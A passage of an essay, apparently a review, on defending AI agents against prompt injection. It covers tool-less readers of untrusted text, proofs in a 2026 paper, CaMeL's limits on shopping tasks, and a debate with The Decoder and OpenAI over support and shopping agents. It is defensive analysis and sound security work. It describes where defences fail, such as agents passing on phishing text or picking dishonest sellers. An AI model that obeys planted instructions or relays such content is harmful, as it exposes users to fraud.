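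If the model that reads a review can pass on only a number, no instruction in the review can get through, however it is worded. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports this kind of secure design with computer-checked proofs. In the designs it covers, an injection can't add a tool call because the model that reads the untrusted text has no tools. The proofs also cover less obvious leaks. In one example, an attacker who sees the full details of refused requests can learn about private notes, but revealing only which tool the system refused to use is harmless.

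The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the sceptics' doubt that anyone can make a model reliably ignore planted text. They claim only that an agent built for one job can be safe even when its model is fooled. David C recommends their paper.

There is still disagreement over how much useful work such agents can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that automated shopping seems unlikely to work safely while the flaw remains. It also criticises OpenAI's comparison with scams for shifting responsibility to users. That criticism is fair if the comparison becomes an excuse for agents that fall for scams. But OpenAI's later example of the support worker places responsibility on the employer, who has to limit the refunds.

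The Decoder is too pessimistic about support agents. Looking up an order, changing a delivery date and issuing a refund within policy are predictable jobs, so a company can write the rules for them in advance. The pessimism is more justified for an agent that searches the open web and chooses which seller to pay, because so much of that job depends on text from strangers. CaMeL's failure on the shopping tasks suggests that securing such an agent can make it much less useful, although the WebShop results suggest that designers can protect at least part of the job without losing much usefulness.

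The guarantees also cover only an agent's actions. CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent misleading text, so a bank's assistant could follow every payment rule and still show a customer a phishing message. A rule against unauthorised actions doesn't help either when the shopper authorised a purchase and the agent picked a dishonest seller. Those cases need the less certain defences, such as removing unfamiliar links from replies, checking the seller's address and training the model to be more suspicious.
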